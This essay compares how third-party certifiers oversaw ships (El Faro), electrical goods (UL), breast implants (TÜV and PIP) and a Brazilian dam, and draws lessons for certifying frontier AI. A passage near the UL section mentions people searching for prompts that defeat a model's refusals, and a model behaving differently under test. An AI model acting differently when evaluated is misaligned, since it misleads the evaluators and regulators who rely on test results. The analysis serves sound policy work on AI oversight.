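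The European test is easier to apply to actual surveys than the French one. When one surveyor does both jobs on the same visit, lawyers applying the French test have to argue over which job he was doing when he looked at a particular bulkhead. The bills that would license AI verifiers raise the same question of how far public work should protect a private checker.

De Bruyne argues that the threat of liability should make classification societies more careful, but that their double role weakens this threat. His best evidence that liability deters carelessness comes from American hospitals, where preventable injuries rose after states capped malpractice damages. Nobody has shown the same effect for ship surveys. His argument is plausible, but a judgment thirteen years after a sinking gives surveyors only a weak incentive to be careful when they inspect a ship.

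### El Faro and the Alternate Compliance Program

*El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015, as the storm that became Hurricane Joaquin was gathering east of the Bahamas. The officers on watch suggested safer courses, but the captain did not take them. Water got into a cargo hold, the ship leaned, the engine stopped, and it drifted side-on to the waves until it sank on 1 October. In *Action by the Commandant* (2017), the head of the U.S. Coast Guard called the captain's decision "by far the most prominent" factor. He also faulted the operator, TOTE, for leaving its captains to deal with heavy weather by themselves.

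El Faro was enrolled in the Alternate Compliance Program, which the Coast Guard began in 1995 after American shipowners complained of paying for two overlapping sets of inspections. Under the program, a classification society inspects the ship, and the Coast Guard issues the official certificate based on the society's findings. Coast Guard inspectors make a shorter visit once a year, mainly to check that the society is doing its job. Only the Coast Guard can refuse or revoke the certificate.

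ABS and the Coast Guard wrote a supplement to cover the parts of American law that ABS's rules and the international conventions left out. They were supposed to revise it every year. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017) reports that the last revision was more than four years old when *El Faro* sank, and that a Coast Guard official told investigators his office lacked the staff to keep up.

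The lifeboat checks on *El Faro* show how two inspectors can both omit the same test. Under the supplement, the crew had to launch each boat and operate it in the water while Coast Guard inspectors watched. An inspector who had examined the ship testified that his office had stopped doing this because it was dangerous, and that he saw little need for it since ABS was supposed to lower the boats. ABS did not require the crew to operate them in the water either, and investigators found no record that anyone had done so in 2015. The omission probably made no difference to the deaths, since the boats were open-topped and useless in a hurricane.

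A fault in the engine's oil supply mattered more. The approved drawing allowed between 18 and 33 inches of oil in the sump, but ABS had checked the design only at 27 inches. *El Faro* sailed with just under 25. The Coast Guard's engineers calculated that at this level, a lean of 18 degrees to port could lift the mouth of the suction pipe out of the oil, which would stop the engine. ABS answered that its rules required the system to work at 15 degrees and did not require the worst lean to be combined with the lowest oil level. The design may therefore have met the rules while allowing oil levels that were unsafe in a storm.

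Three weeks before the loss, ABS also sent a surveyor to check boiler repairs. She had never surveyed a boiler test on a ship in service. ABS required surveyors to complete two "repair tasks" to qualify, and repairs to pipes or the hull counted.

### The rest of the fleet

*El Faro* lay more than 15,000 feet down, so investigators examined her sister ship *El Yunque*, which had the same operator, the same classification society and much the same design. In February 2016 they tapped the steel inside one of her ventilation trunks with a hammer, a normal test, and the hammer went through plate that was supposed to be watertight. The local Coast Guard commander then ordered them to stop because the test went beyond the scope of that day's audit.

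ABS gave TOTE 30 days to make permanent repairs, and the ship kept sailing. In May an ABS surveyor testified that the other trunks he had sampled were in good condition. That month Coast Guard inspectors in the Seattle area found holes in more of the ventilation ducts and in the ship's side. TOTE eventually scrapped the ship. Investigators thought similar decay, an open hatch and open ventilation dampers had probably let water into *El Faro*.

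The U.S. Coast Guard then widened the inquiry to the whole programme. A team of its most experienced inspectors visited enrolled ships that seemed risky because of their age, type or history. All complied fully on paper, but several were in very poor condition. Owners scrapped three after the visits, and the Coast Guard temporarily barred two more from sailing. The team had picked the ships most likely to be bad, so these results are weak evidence about the average ship in the programme. A better measure is the 13 no-sail orders the Coast Guard issued in 2016 among the programme's 110 dry cargo and vehicle ships, all of which a society had been inspecting on its behalf.

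The records looked clean partly because Coast Guard inspectors who found a defect on an enrolled ship usually told the society about it without issuing a formal notice, so nothing went into the Coast Guard's database. Investigators also found that society surveyors were reluctant to delay a commercial ship, and that nobody held a society to account when it missed an obvious fault. The Coast Guard had included *El Faro* on a list of ships to receive extra scrutiny in 2016, but the list was still circulating within headquarters when she sank.

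### The Coast Guard's defence of delegation

The Commandant accepted most of this. He wrote that ABS, which classed 92% of the large American merchant fleet, had repeatedly failed to find or resolve long-standing defects. He criticized his own service nearly as strongly, saying it had "failed to adequately oversee the third party" and had let its skills and policies for oversight decline.

He still refused to abandon delegation, arguing that it had gone from an option to a necessity for both the Coast Guard and the industry, and that poor surveys on some ships did not mean the whole system was unsound.

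An earlier Commandant had taken the same position after the *Marine Electric*, an old coal carrier, sank off Virginia in February 1983, killing 31 of her 34 crew. ABS and the Coast Guard had both passed the ship. The investigating board criticized the practice of relying on third parties. The Commandant disagreed, conceding only that the surveys of that ship had been poor. Thirty-four years later the Coast Guard cited his reply as a precedent, while acknowledging that it now depended on third parties far more heavily.

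The argument from necessity is strong, since the Coast Guard could not have hired and trained enough inspectors to take the work back quickly. But the Coast Guard was partly responsible for its own dependence. A government that delegates inspections can lose the staff who can recognise a bad one. Around 2012 the Coast Guard had closed its centre of expertise on older ships and abolished the post that gave societies a single contact at headquarters. Some local commanders lacked the experience to overrule a society and stop a ship.

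The Commandant promised training for his inspectors and a procedure for barring individual surveyors from government work. His investigators had asked him to send Coast Guard staff to more of the societies' audits. He agreed to send them only where data showed a higher risk. This approach is efficient if the data are good, but the data had not been good. In 2018 Congress required the Coast Guard to keep an office that oversees the societies.

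### Recognition, fines and published records

Europe changed its rules sooner because oil spills had fouled its beaches. The EU had regulated classification societies since a 1994 directive, and it tightened the rules in 2001 (Okere, 2007, *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective*). A larger set of laws followed in 2009. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, French officials called it the "Erika III" package and said one of its aims was to monitor the societies more closely.

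Under the 2009 rules, a classification society needs recognition from the European Commission before it can inspect and certify ships on behalf of an EU country. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years, with help from the EU's maritime safety agency. It can fine a society up to 5% of its average yearly turnover from the regulated work, or withdraw its recognition. The Commission can fine a society for poor work without waiting for a shipwreck or proving that a particular survey caused one, so it can act much sooner than a court can.

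The rules also address class-hopping. When a ship changes classification societies, the old society must hand over the ship's complete history, including overdue surveys and repairs, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with the overdue work. If that had been enforced in 1998, RINA would at least have had the *Erika*'s full file, though it would still have had to act on what its own surveyors saw.

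Port state control is a check that does not depend on the shipowner's choice of classification society. Inspectors from the visited country choose which ships to board. Under the Paris Memorandum, an agreement among European countries and Canada, they also decide whether a detained ship's society should have caught its defects. The Memorandum publishes the results over three years and grades each society from high to very low. Ships classed by a low-graded society are more likely to be inspected, which gives owners a reason to avoid it.

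In the tables of the early 2020s, the big international societies, including ABS and RINA, were in the top band. The weaker grades went mostly to small societies outside the international association. The tables therefore show real differences between certifiers, but they are much better for identifying the worst than for ranking the best. Detentions that inspectors blame on a society are rare, and a society with many old ships will tend to have more of these detentions however good its surveyors are.

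The Coast Guard had a similar system for foreign ships long before *El Faro* sank. It published detention rates by flag, considered whether a ship's classification society shared the blame for its detention, and sent inspectors more often to ships whose societies had poor records. It did none of this for American ships in its own programme, so it knew less about how well the societies worked for it than for other governments. After the sinking, it agreed to also publish yearly figures on American ships, including the no-sail orders that a society's surveyors should have made unnecessary.

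Published records depend on what inspectors can see during a few hours in port, so they can be misleading. The *Erika*'s rating, for example, improved in its last year. In May 1998 Norwegian inspectors had found eleven faults, including hull corrosion, and asked later ports to give the ship priority for inspection. A year later, inspectors in Sardinia carried out what they called an extended inspection, but they checked only the ship's certificates, found them in order and removed the priority.

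## Underwriters Laboratories and the certification of electrical goods

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American organisation that tests electrical and other goods against safety standards and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. Like Lloyd's Register, it started as a service to insurers and later came to be funded by fees from the firms whose products it tested. No general law ever required UL certification. For most of the twentieth century an American company could legally sell an untested toaster, though it would have had trouble finding a shop to stock it.

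### The insurers' laboratory

The 1893 world's fair in Chicago used about 160,000 electric bulbs, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Miles of new wiring ran through buildings faced with plaster and jute, and the insurers considered refusing to cover them. They sent for William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, and agreed to cover the buildings partly because of his findings. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, tells the story in a somewhat proud tone but also discusses money and quarrels openly.

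Merrill's Boston employers had turned down his request to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but two insurers' groups in the Midwest now backed him. He set up above a fire patrol station with $350 of equipment and ran his first test on 24 March 1894, on an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and non-absorbent. He found that it resisted fire but should not be treated as non-absorbent or as an insulator. UL and the fire insurers later helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools, though their tests measured how it behaved in a fire and not how its dust affected people's lungs.

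The laboratory completed 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, began to contribute, and by Merrill's account the insurers eventually put in about a quarter of a million dollars. The Board and UL ended this funding in 1917, and from then on UL relied on manufacturers' fees. The Board feared that manufacturers would sue it over UL's verdicts, as some already had, and Merrill wanted outsiders to stop thinking that UL served the insurers' agenda.

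The insurers stopped funding UL but kept much of their influence over it. Councils of outside experts, many of them underwriters, had to approve the laboratory's findings, and a manager from a fire insurance company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. UL charged manufacturers whether or not their products passed. About half of the products failed in those years, and UL's engineers took pride in not working as consultants to the manufacturers whose products had failed.

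### How the mark became hard to avoid

Insurers used UL's listings to judge risks. The National Fire Protection Association incorporated UL's test results into its model safety codes, and by 1977 UL was sending more than 100,000 directories and supplements to local inspectors and other interested parties. UL's listings were slow to become widely known. When UL's president toured the country in 1959, he found that surprisingly few building inspectors had heard of its listings for building materials.

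Retailers also pushed manufacturers towards UL certification. Sears sold thousands of UL-certified products, and the home-improvement chain Lowe's made UL its preferred certifier in 2003. In the 1950s, European goods without the UL label were not reaching American buyers. UL began authorising factory inspections across Europe in 1955, and one of its executives later wrote that the main reason was fear of an antitrust case.

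Federal law gave the mark more force in the workplace. In 1970 Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose rules named UL as a laboratory that could certify workplace equipment. MET Laboratories, a small competitor in Baltimore, sued to have UL's name removed and won. In 1988 OSHA issued a replacement rule that lets any laboratory apply to become a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, and MET became the first under it in 1989.

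OSHA checks that an applicant laboratory has the equipment, staff and written procedures to test against particular standards. The laboratory must also inspect factories, watch for misuse of its mark and handle complaints. It must be completely independent of the companies that make, sell or use the products it tests, though it may charge them fees. OSHA audits the laboratories and leaves product testing to them.

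Recognised laboratories can test against the same UL standards, so none of them can attract clients by offering weaker ones. They can still compete on price and speed, and perhaps on how they interpret borderline results. Underwriters Laboratories describes how this competition changed the organisation. A new president, hired from outside in 2001, cut 2,400 jobs and hired 2,500 people, and by 2004 nearly half the staff had been there for less than four years. He also put 400 customer-service agents between the engineers and their clients. Engineers who rarely meet a client may find it easier to fail the client's product, but UL had lost so much experience that it later rehired some of the people it had dismissed. Revenue and market share grew, but this does not show whether the testing got better or worse.

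### From the standard to the mark

Certification begins with a published standard, which describes the hazards of a type of product and the tests the product must pass. A manufacturer can read the standard and design to it before paying for a test. Since the late 1990s, UL has involved outside experts from the start of drafting.

The manufacturer then applies and sends as many samples as UL asks for, often one of a large machine and many of a small device. Engineers try to find the point at which the product fails. In the 1960s, UL engineer John Drengenberg was testing radios that an Indiana company made for Sears. One cracked open in an impact test, far enough for someone to touch a live part inside. The company reinforced the base, and some months later Drengenberg saw the reinforcement on a radio in a Sears shop.

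If the samples pass, UL lists the product and allows the manufacturer to use the mark. The scope of the approval varies. A "listed" product has safeguards against the reasonably foreseeable hazards to life and property. UL may have evaluated a "classified" product for fire and shock but not for radiation. A "recognised" component is one that UL has approved for use inside another product.

UL tests only a few units of a product, but its mark goes on every one, so it needs some assurance that the factory is still making the same thing. Its inspectors visit unannounced and compare the units being made with a handbook written for that product. In 1969 UL increased these visits from one a year to four. Congress had been considering a larger federal role in product safety, and the threat of a public competitor seems to have made UL stricter. In 1977 UL made 254,000 factory inspections and issued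 two billion marks, or one inspection for roughly every 7,900 marks.

A manufacturer that stops meeting the requirements can lose the right to use the mark. Under a contract clause that UL introduced in 1969, manufacturers must also reimburse UL for losses it suffers from marking a product that doesn't meet the requirements. The clause puts the cost on the company best placed to prevent the fault, but it also means UL has less to lose if it carelessly certifies a faulty product.

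### A nonprofit with a listed company

UL was a nonprofit for more than a century. In 2011 its trustees approved a plan to move testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, and to keep research and standards in the nonprofit parent. A separate nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, now handles the standards work.

In April 2024 the nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement sold 38.87 million UL Solutions shares to the public at $28 each, as reported by Latham & Watkins (2024), a law firm that worked on the deal. UL Solutions received none of the money. The nonprofit said it would spend the proceeds on standards, advocacy and safety research.

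The two organisations are legally separate but closely tied. At the end of 2025 the standards body owned 61.6% of the company's stock and held 94.1% of the votes, according to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The company may not hire a new chief executive without the standards body's consent. Four of the company's directors also sit on the board of the standards body, its nonprofit parent, or both. The company warns investors in the report that a new standard could force customers to redesign their products, and that those customers might then act in ways that hurt the company. Because the standards body depends on the company's value, it has some reason to be lenient with the company's customers, but it might equally gain from standards that require more testing.

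The accounts also show that the company earns more from products that pass, despite the old rule that clients pay whether they pass or fail. Certification testing brought in about 28% of the company's $3.1 billion revenue in 2025, while follow-up inspections, label fees and other continuing services brought in 33%. A product that never passes brings in none of that continuing income. The company now sells advice as well, and the report lists a real or perceived conflict between advising and certifying as a risk.

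### Federal Pacific's circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a wire carries too much, before the wire overheats. Federal Pacific Electric sold its "Stab-Lok" breakers with UL's label, and they went into millions of American homes. In June 1980 Federal Pacific's new owner, Reliance Electric, told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, that many of the breakers did not fully comply with UL's requirements. When the agency closed the case, it stated that its own tests had confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests (CPSC, 1983).

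Reliance told its investors in a 1982 securities filing that Federal Pacific had won UL's approval "through the use of deceptive and improper practices", as quoted in Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018). A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had broken the state's consumer fraud law by cheating in the tests, according to the court notice reproduced in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*. A technical report published by InspectAPedia (2007) describes long-standing cheating in the tests for both getting and keeping the UL label.

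The standard was adequate here, since the breakers failed when tested honestly. The sample testing and the follow-up both missed the problem because the manufacturer could tamper with the evidence. The government learned of it only when a new owner, with access to the company's records and a reason to worry about what it had bought, reported it.

It is less clear how much harm the breakers did. The CPSC closed its investigation in March 1983 because its data did not establish a serious risk of injury, but it did not find that the breakers were safe. A defective breaker may go unnoticed for decades, because it looks the same as a working one until there is an overload.

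### The Omega sprinklers

Central Sprinkler, a Pennsylvania company, made between nine and ten million Omega fire sprinklers from 1982 to July 1998, according to its settlement with the CPSC. The sprinklers carried UL's label. The agency alleged in its recall notice that, on average, 30% to 40% of those removed from buildings around the country and tested failed to activate properly (CPSC (1998)). In some buildings every one failed, according to Fire Engineering's *CPSC and Central recall Omega fire sprinklers*.

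According to Fire Engineering's *“Almost” is not good enough for sprinklers*, an opinion piece very hostile to UL, 30% of 800 sprinklers from the field fell short in UL's own tests, but UL blamed contaminants in the water and defended the design. The CPSC sued Central in March 1998 and got a recall of about 8.4 million sprinklers that October. UL still listed the sprinklers at that point, and Central asked UL to withdraw the listing as part of the settlement.

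UL's point about the water had some merit. When Central recalled another 35 million sprinklers in 2001, the CPSC (2001) said that minerals, salts and other contaminants could affect their rubber seals. But sprinklers are permanently connected to water pipes, so a standard lacks a necessary test if it passes sprinklers that ordinary impurities can disable.

The standard therefore looks like the main failure, and nothing suggests that Central cheated with its samples. Factory visits were of little use because they compare new units with the approved design, and these sprinklers failed after years in a pipe. Routine checks on old sprinklers would have caught the problem cheaply. At a 30% failure rate, a sample of ten sprinklers from ten different buildings would include at least one bad one 97% of the time. UL eventually had far better evidence than that and still did not withdraw the listing,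 so its withdrawal process failed too.

### Why the method usually works, and what carries over to AI

These are two bad cases among billions of marked products, and the method has several advantages. Most tests of electrical goods are cheap, and another laboratory can repeat them. Radio designs change slowly enough that a test in March still applies to the radios on sale in June. Mistakes also tend to cause small losses, such as a scorched worktop or a shock, well before they cause a disaster. From early on, UL printed reports of electrical fires and accidents in its newsletter, and insurers could learn from claims.

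Breakers and sprinklers lack that last advantage, because they do nothing until an emergency and so everyday use does not reveal a fault. Many safeguards on frontier models have the same problem. A filter meant to stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon may seldom face a capable attacker, so a year without incidents is little evidence of how it would perform against one.

Frontier models partly meet the first condition. Evaluators can put thousands of automated questions to a model at little cost, and every copy of a model is identical, so they need to worry less than UL about variation on the production line. But people deliberately search for prompts that defeat a model's refusals, which is not a problem UL faces when it tests a toaster's insulation. A model that passes ten thousand ordinary prompts may still fail on one of these. Tests that need human experts are also slower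 and harder to repeat. Results can also mislead without the deliberate rigging that Federal Pacific carried out, because a model may behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it.

Frontier AI mostly fails the second condition, a stable product, because models change so often. A certifier could confirm that a company is running the same weights it submitted, much as an inspector compares a radio with the handbook. But once the weights change, it would be hard to tell which old results still hold.

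AI often causes small losses, including wrong answers and leaked data, and a certifier could learn from them. But they are a poor guide to the rare catastrophes that most concern governments. Insurers have the same difficulty, which matters for proposals to require AI developers to carry insurance.

UL Solutions has begun to certify AI, but so far only AI built into products, which is close to its existing work. Its framework, UL 3115, came out on 31 October 2025. UL Solutions says the framework covers robustness, reliability, privacy, security and freedom from bias, among other things. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a document that UL can certify against before a full consensus standard exists.

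The first two certificates followed in March 2026, for Qcells' energy management system and a smart-building platform called Omniconn (UL Solutions (2026)). Both products have a specific purpose, so an assessor can define what counts as failure. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose, and certifying a building controller that contains one would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The company offers training and advisory services alongside its assessments and will verify marketing claims, according to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*.

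## TÜV certificates, PIP breast implants and the Brumadinho dam

American law never required toasters to carry UL's mark, but the European Union requires breast implants to have a certificate from a notified body, a company that an EU government has designated to assess products. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French firm that secretly filled its implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland's auditors missed the fraud. TÜV SÜD is a separate German company, though both grew out of the associations that inspected steam boilers in the nineteenth century. In 2018 its engineers declared a mining dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, stable even though their own calculations had given a worrying result. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people.

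### How the notified-body system works

PIP sold its implants under a 1993 EU directive. According to *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, a report on PIP by the French health ministry and the medical-device agency AFSSAPS, the directive set essential health and safety requirements and left manufacturers considerable freedom in how to meet them. Makers of the simplest devices could certify themselves, while all others needed a notified body.

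Breast implants have been in the highest risk class since 2003. The manufacturer of a device in that class wrote a technical file and could take it to any notified body in Europe. The body examined the design and audited the factory's quality system, the written procedures meant to make every unit match the design. If both were satisfactory, it issued two certificates. The manufacturer then declared that its product conformed, applied the CE mark and could sell across the whole European market. The notified body usually returned once a year, and the manufacturer had to tell it before changing anything, including a raw material.

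The manufacturer paid for all this, and a certificate from the most lenient body in Europe gave access to the same market as one from the strictest.

Governments designated the notified bodies in their own countries and could ask them for information, but did not automatically receive their audit reports. France therefore relied on a German company, under German supervision, to check a French factory.

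### What TÜV Rheinland checked and what PIP hid

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991. The company hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, and later to examine the design file for its silicone implants, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the design, which specified a medical gel from the American supplier Nusil.

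By then PIP had been using another gel for more than a year. French criminal investigators found that the company began using it in October 2002. The substitute was cheap and homemade, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper.

TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It never had an implant tested. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming. The firm also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computerised records.

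But PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and PIP bought none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors were in the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004, and checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in their audits. They had access to records showing that PIP could not have been filling its implants with the approved gel.

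### How the fraud came to light

The first warnings came from surgeons. One surgeon in Marseille sent AFSSAPS 13 reports of problems with PIP implants in 2008 and 2009. He also emailed the agency, sent a reminder eleven months later, in October 2009, and got an answer in March 2010.

AFSSAPS monitored ruptures but used a poor measure. In 2009, PIP itself reported 124 ruptures, while French doctors and hospitals reported 29. Most other manufacturers reported no incidents, so the agency attributed PIP's high numbers to over-reporting and compared brands using only the doctors' reports. On that measure, PIP's cumulative rupture rate was 0.11% of implants sold, slightly below one rival's. Counting every report, it was 0.61%. The agency's choice was reasonable, but after the scandal broke, doctors disclosed 109 earlier ruptures that they had not reported at the time.

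On 26 November 2009 an expert on the agency's incident committee passed on a tip-off with photographs of drums of raw material that was not Nusil's. One drum had PIP's name and town on its label. Inspectors went to the factory nearly four months later, in mid-March 2010, and found that PIP had made many implants with a gel that was not in the approved file. The agency suspended sales on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. In 2016 an appeal court convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

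The state inspectors found the fraud within days of arriving, but they had been told where to look. Until then, the public agency had done no better with its incident reports than TÜV had with the purchase records.

### How many women, and how much harm

Nobody has an exact count of the women affected. PIP sold about 73,000 silicone implants in France between 2001 and 2009, and most women who have them for cosmetic reasons have two. It exported many more. The press report *Thousands of breast implant victims will get payouts after court ruling* gives a rough estimate of up to 400,000 women worldwide, including 60,000 in Colombia and 47,000 in Britain. PIP did not use the unapproved gel in every implant.

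The harm to health is also uncertain. By January 2012, the French rupture rate based on doctors' reports was about 1%, several times that of other brands, but publicity had greatly increased reporting. Rates in a survey of surgeons ranged from zero to 11%, so quality may have varied between batches. France's cancer institute found no increase in the two cancers it examined. French officials analysed 501 cases in which women had surgery to remove their implants as a precaution, because they could not know what the implants contained. In 467 of these cases, there was neither a fault in the implant nor a complication.

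### Schmitt and the duty to inspect

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. German courts rejected her claim twice, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the European Court of Justice what the directive required.

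The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. It did have a duty "to be alert", and if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps, which could include any of those three. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from one.

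The ruling is a fair reading of a directive that said a body "may" make unannounced visits. Its weakness is that a certifier must investigate only when it has evidence of a problem, which it is less likely to find if it inspects little. TÜV had never inspected PIP's business documents, so the German courts had no sign that it had seen anything suspicious. The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim for good in June 2017.

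### The French judgments

French judges applied the same rule but reached the opposite result, because they had evidence from a criminal investigation that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department. Even with that evidence, they took ten years to settle the point.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
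| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling quashed; case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed; some questions sent to Lyon |

After the first judgment, TÜV paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported when the 2015 ruling went in TÜV's favour. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the judges accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in all. They rejected claims from another 6,205 women whose papers did not show that they had the certified model.

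TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it and that the directive required only periodic audits by sampling. It said that comparing gel purchases with implant output was difficult. PIP bought seven other silicone gels from the same supplier and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to isolate one gel's orders, work out how much each product needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also pointed out that the rupture rate of PIP's implants had been about average until 2007, and that the law did not entitle it to receive incident reports.

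This answer is weak for 2004, though it would be strong in an ordinary year. The auditors needed to notice only that a factory making thousands of implants had bought none of the gel it was supposed to use in them. Purchases had been falling for two years, so leftover stock could hardly explain the gap. The judges considered it an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit, which they thought would have uncovered the fraud.

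The French subsidiary that supplied most of the auditors had a commercial relationship with PIP to protect. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the subsidiary's staff played down the faults they found and recommended keeping the certificate. It had done business with PIP since 1997, had grown steadily closer to the company and had set the notified body's fee. The Paris judges noted that two people had both audited PIP and handled the financial side of its certification. TÜV replied that most of these facts dated from after 2006 and did not prove a lack of independence.

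The Cour de cassation confirmed that both TÜV companies were at fault, but found that the lower courts had set the wrong start dates for their liability. The Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. In one distributor's case, the Paris judges had set the start at September 2006, although the missing purchases were visible in 2004. The court also allowed claims from women outside the EU, many of them in Colombia and Venezuela, because they too had trusted the CE mark. A private German certificate had in effect become a health guarantee in countries whose governments had no say over the certifier.

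The court has held to this position since. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite rulings of January and June 2024 that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect. The medical journal Prescrire concluded that judges are essential for holding manufacturers and notified bodies responsible. Courts are also slow. The final ruling on fault came thirteen years after the fraud became public, the same delay as in the French case over the *Erika*.

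### The fictitious hip

TÜV could say in its defence that PIP had lied to it. In 2012 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested what certifiers would accept when the manufacturer's file disclosed the product's problems.

Undercover reporters invented a metal-on-metal hip replacement, the "Changi TMH", and modelled it on a hip that its maker had recalled worldwide over safety. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The design passed, Medindia reported, even though the dossier stated that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal in the body.

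The reporters found many organisations selling certification. In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes going to an office block in Seoul to meet one that offered certification for Europe. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that some bodies competed for the work and advised on how to package foreign products as locally made.

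A sting like this cannot show how often defective real devices were approved. The hip had no factory to audit, and the sting recorded sales talk rather than a decision to certify. But Europe had nearly 80 notified bodies at the time, and a manufacturer needed approval from only one.

### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted in April 2017 and applied from May 2021. Several of its rules seem to respond to the PIP case. A notified body must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. For the highest-risk class, its yearly surveillance must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials bought matches the number of devices made. That check would have caught PIP in 2004. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare the computing power the company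 used with the training runs it declared.

Other rules govern the relationship between certifier and client. An auditor generally may not lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. To make it harder to shop around, a manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.

The EU also made the designation of notified bodies stricter. Experts from the European Commission and other countries now join the national authority when it assesses a notified body, so a government can no longer approve its country's notified bodies without outside scrutiny. For certain high-risk implants, an independent panel may also review the notified body's judgement of the clinical evidence.

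Under the regulation, manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, although experiments in other industries suggest that inspectors report more honestly when the firm they inspect neither chooses nor pays them.

### The bottleneck

Every existing notified body had to apply again under the new rules, and many dropped out or waited years. Only about 20 had been designated when the regulation took effect in May 2021, and about 50 by 2025. The designated bodies had to assess new devices and reassess thousands of older ones. By the Commission's count, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. A certificate commonly took more than a year.

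Some manufacturers planned to withdraw products, and hospitals feared shortages. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get new certificates for older devices. This kept useful devices on sale, but it also let manufacturers keep selling devices that had passed only the old assessment, in some cases for almost six more years.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the rules. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, routine audits would be less frequent, and notified bodies would make surprise visits only when they had a reason for concern. Some relief is easy to justify, since much of the backlog is paperwork for devices with long safety records. The change to surprise visits is harder to defend, because it would bring back something close to the rule in Schmitt, and PIP's auditors went years without seeing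 a reason for concern. One unannounced visit every five years is also probably a small part of the cost.

A government that wants strict certifiers for AI would face the same shortage, probably a worse one, because few people can do the work. If it sets a deadline before enough certifiers exist, it will have to choose between blocking products and postponing the law.

### The dam at Brumadinho

Dam I, owned by the mining company Vale, stood above an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. It held back tailings, the wet, sandy waste left after the ore is extracted. Brazilian rules required an engineer to sign regular declarations that such dams were stable. Vale hired TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary to assess Dam I, and the subsidiary's engineers signed declarations in June and September 2018.

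Engineers express the stability of a slope as a factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the stress that it has to bear:

factor of safety = available strength ÷ strength needed to stay in place

A slope with a factor of safety of 1.0 is on the point of failing, and one at 1.3 has 30% more strength than it needs. Engineers need this margin because they have to estimate a dam's strength from samples. Loose, waterlogged tailings are especially dangerous because a small disturbance can make them lose most of their strength at once and flow like a liquid. Engineers run a separate calculation for this process, called liquefaction, and the usual minimum for it is 1.3.

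TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the dam. If they had overestimated the strength of the tailings by 10%, an ordinary error in this kind of work, the true factor would have been 1.09 ÷ 1.1, or 0.99, and the dam would have been expected to fail. With the same error, a dam rated at 1.3 would still have a factor of 1.18.

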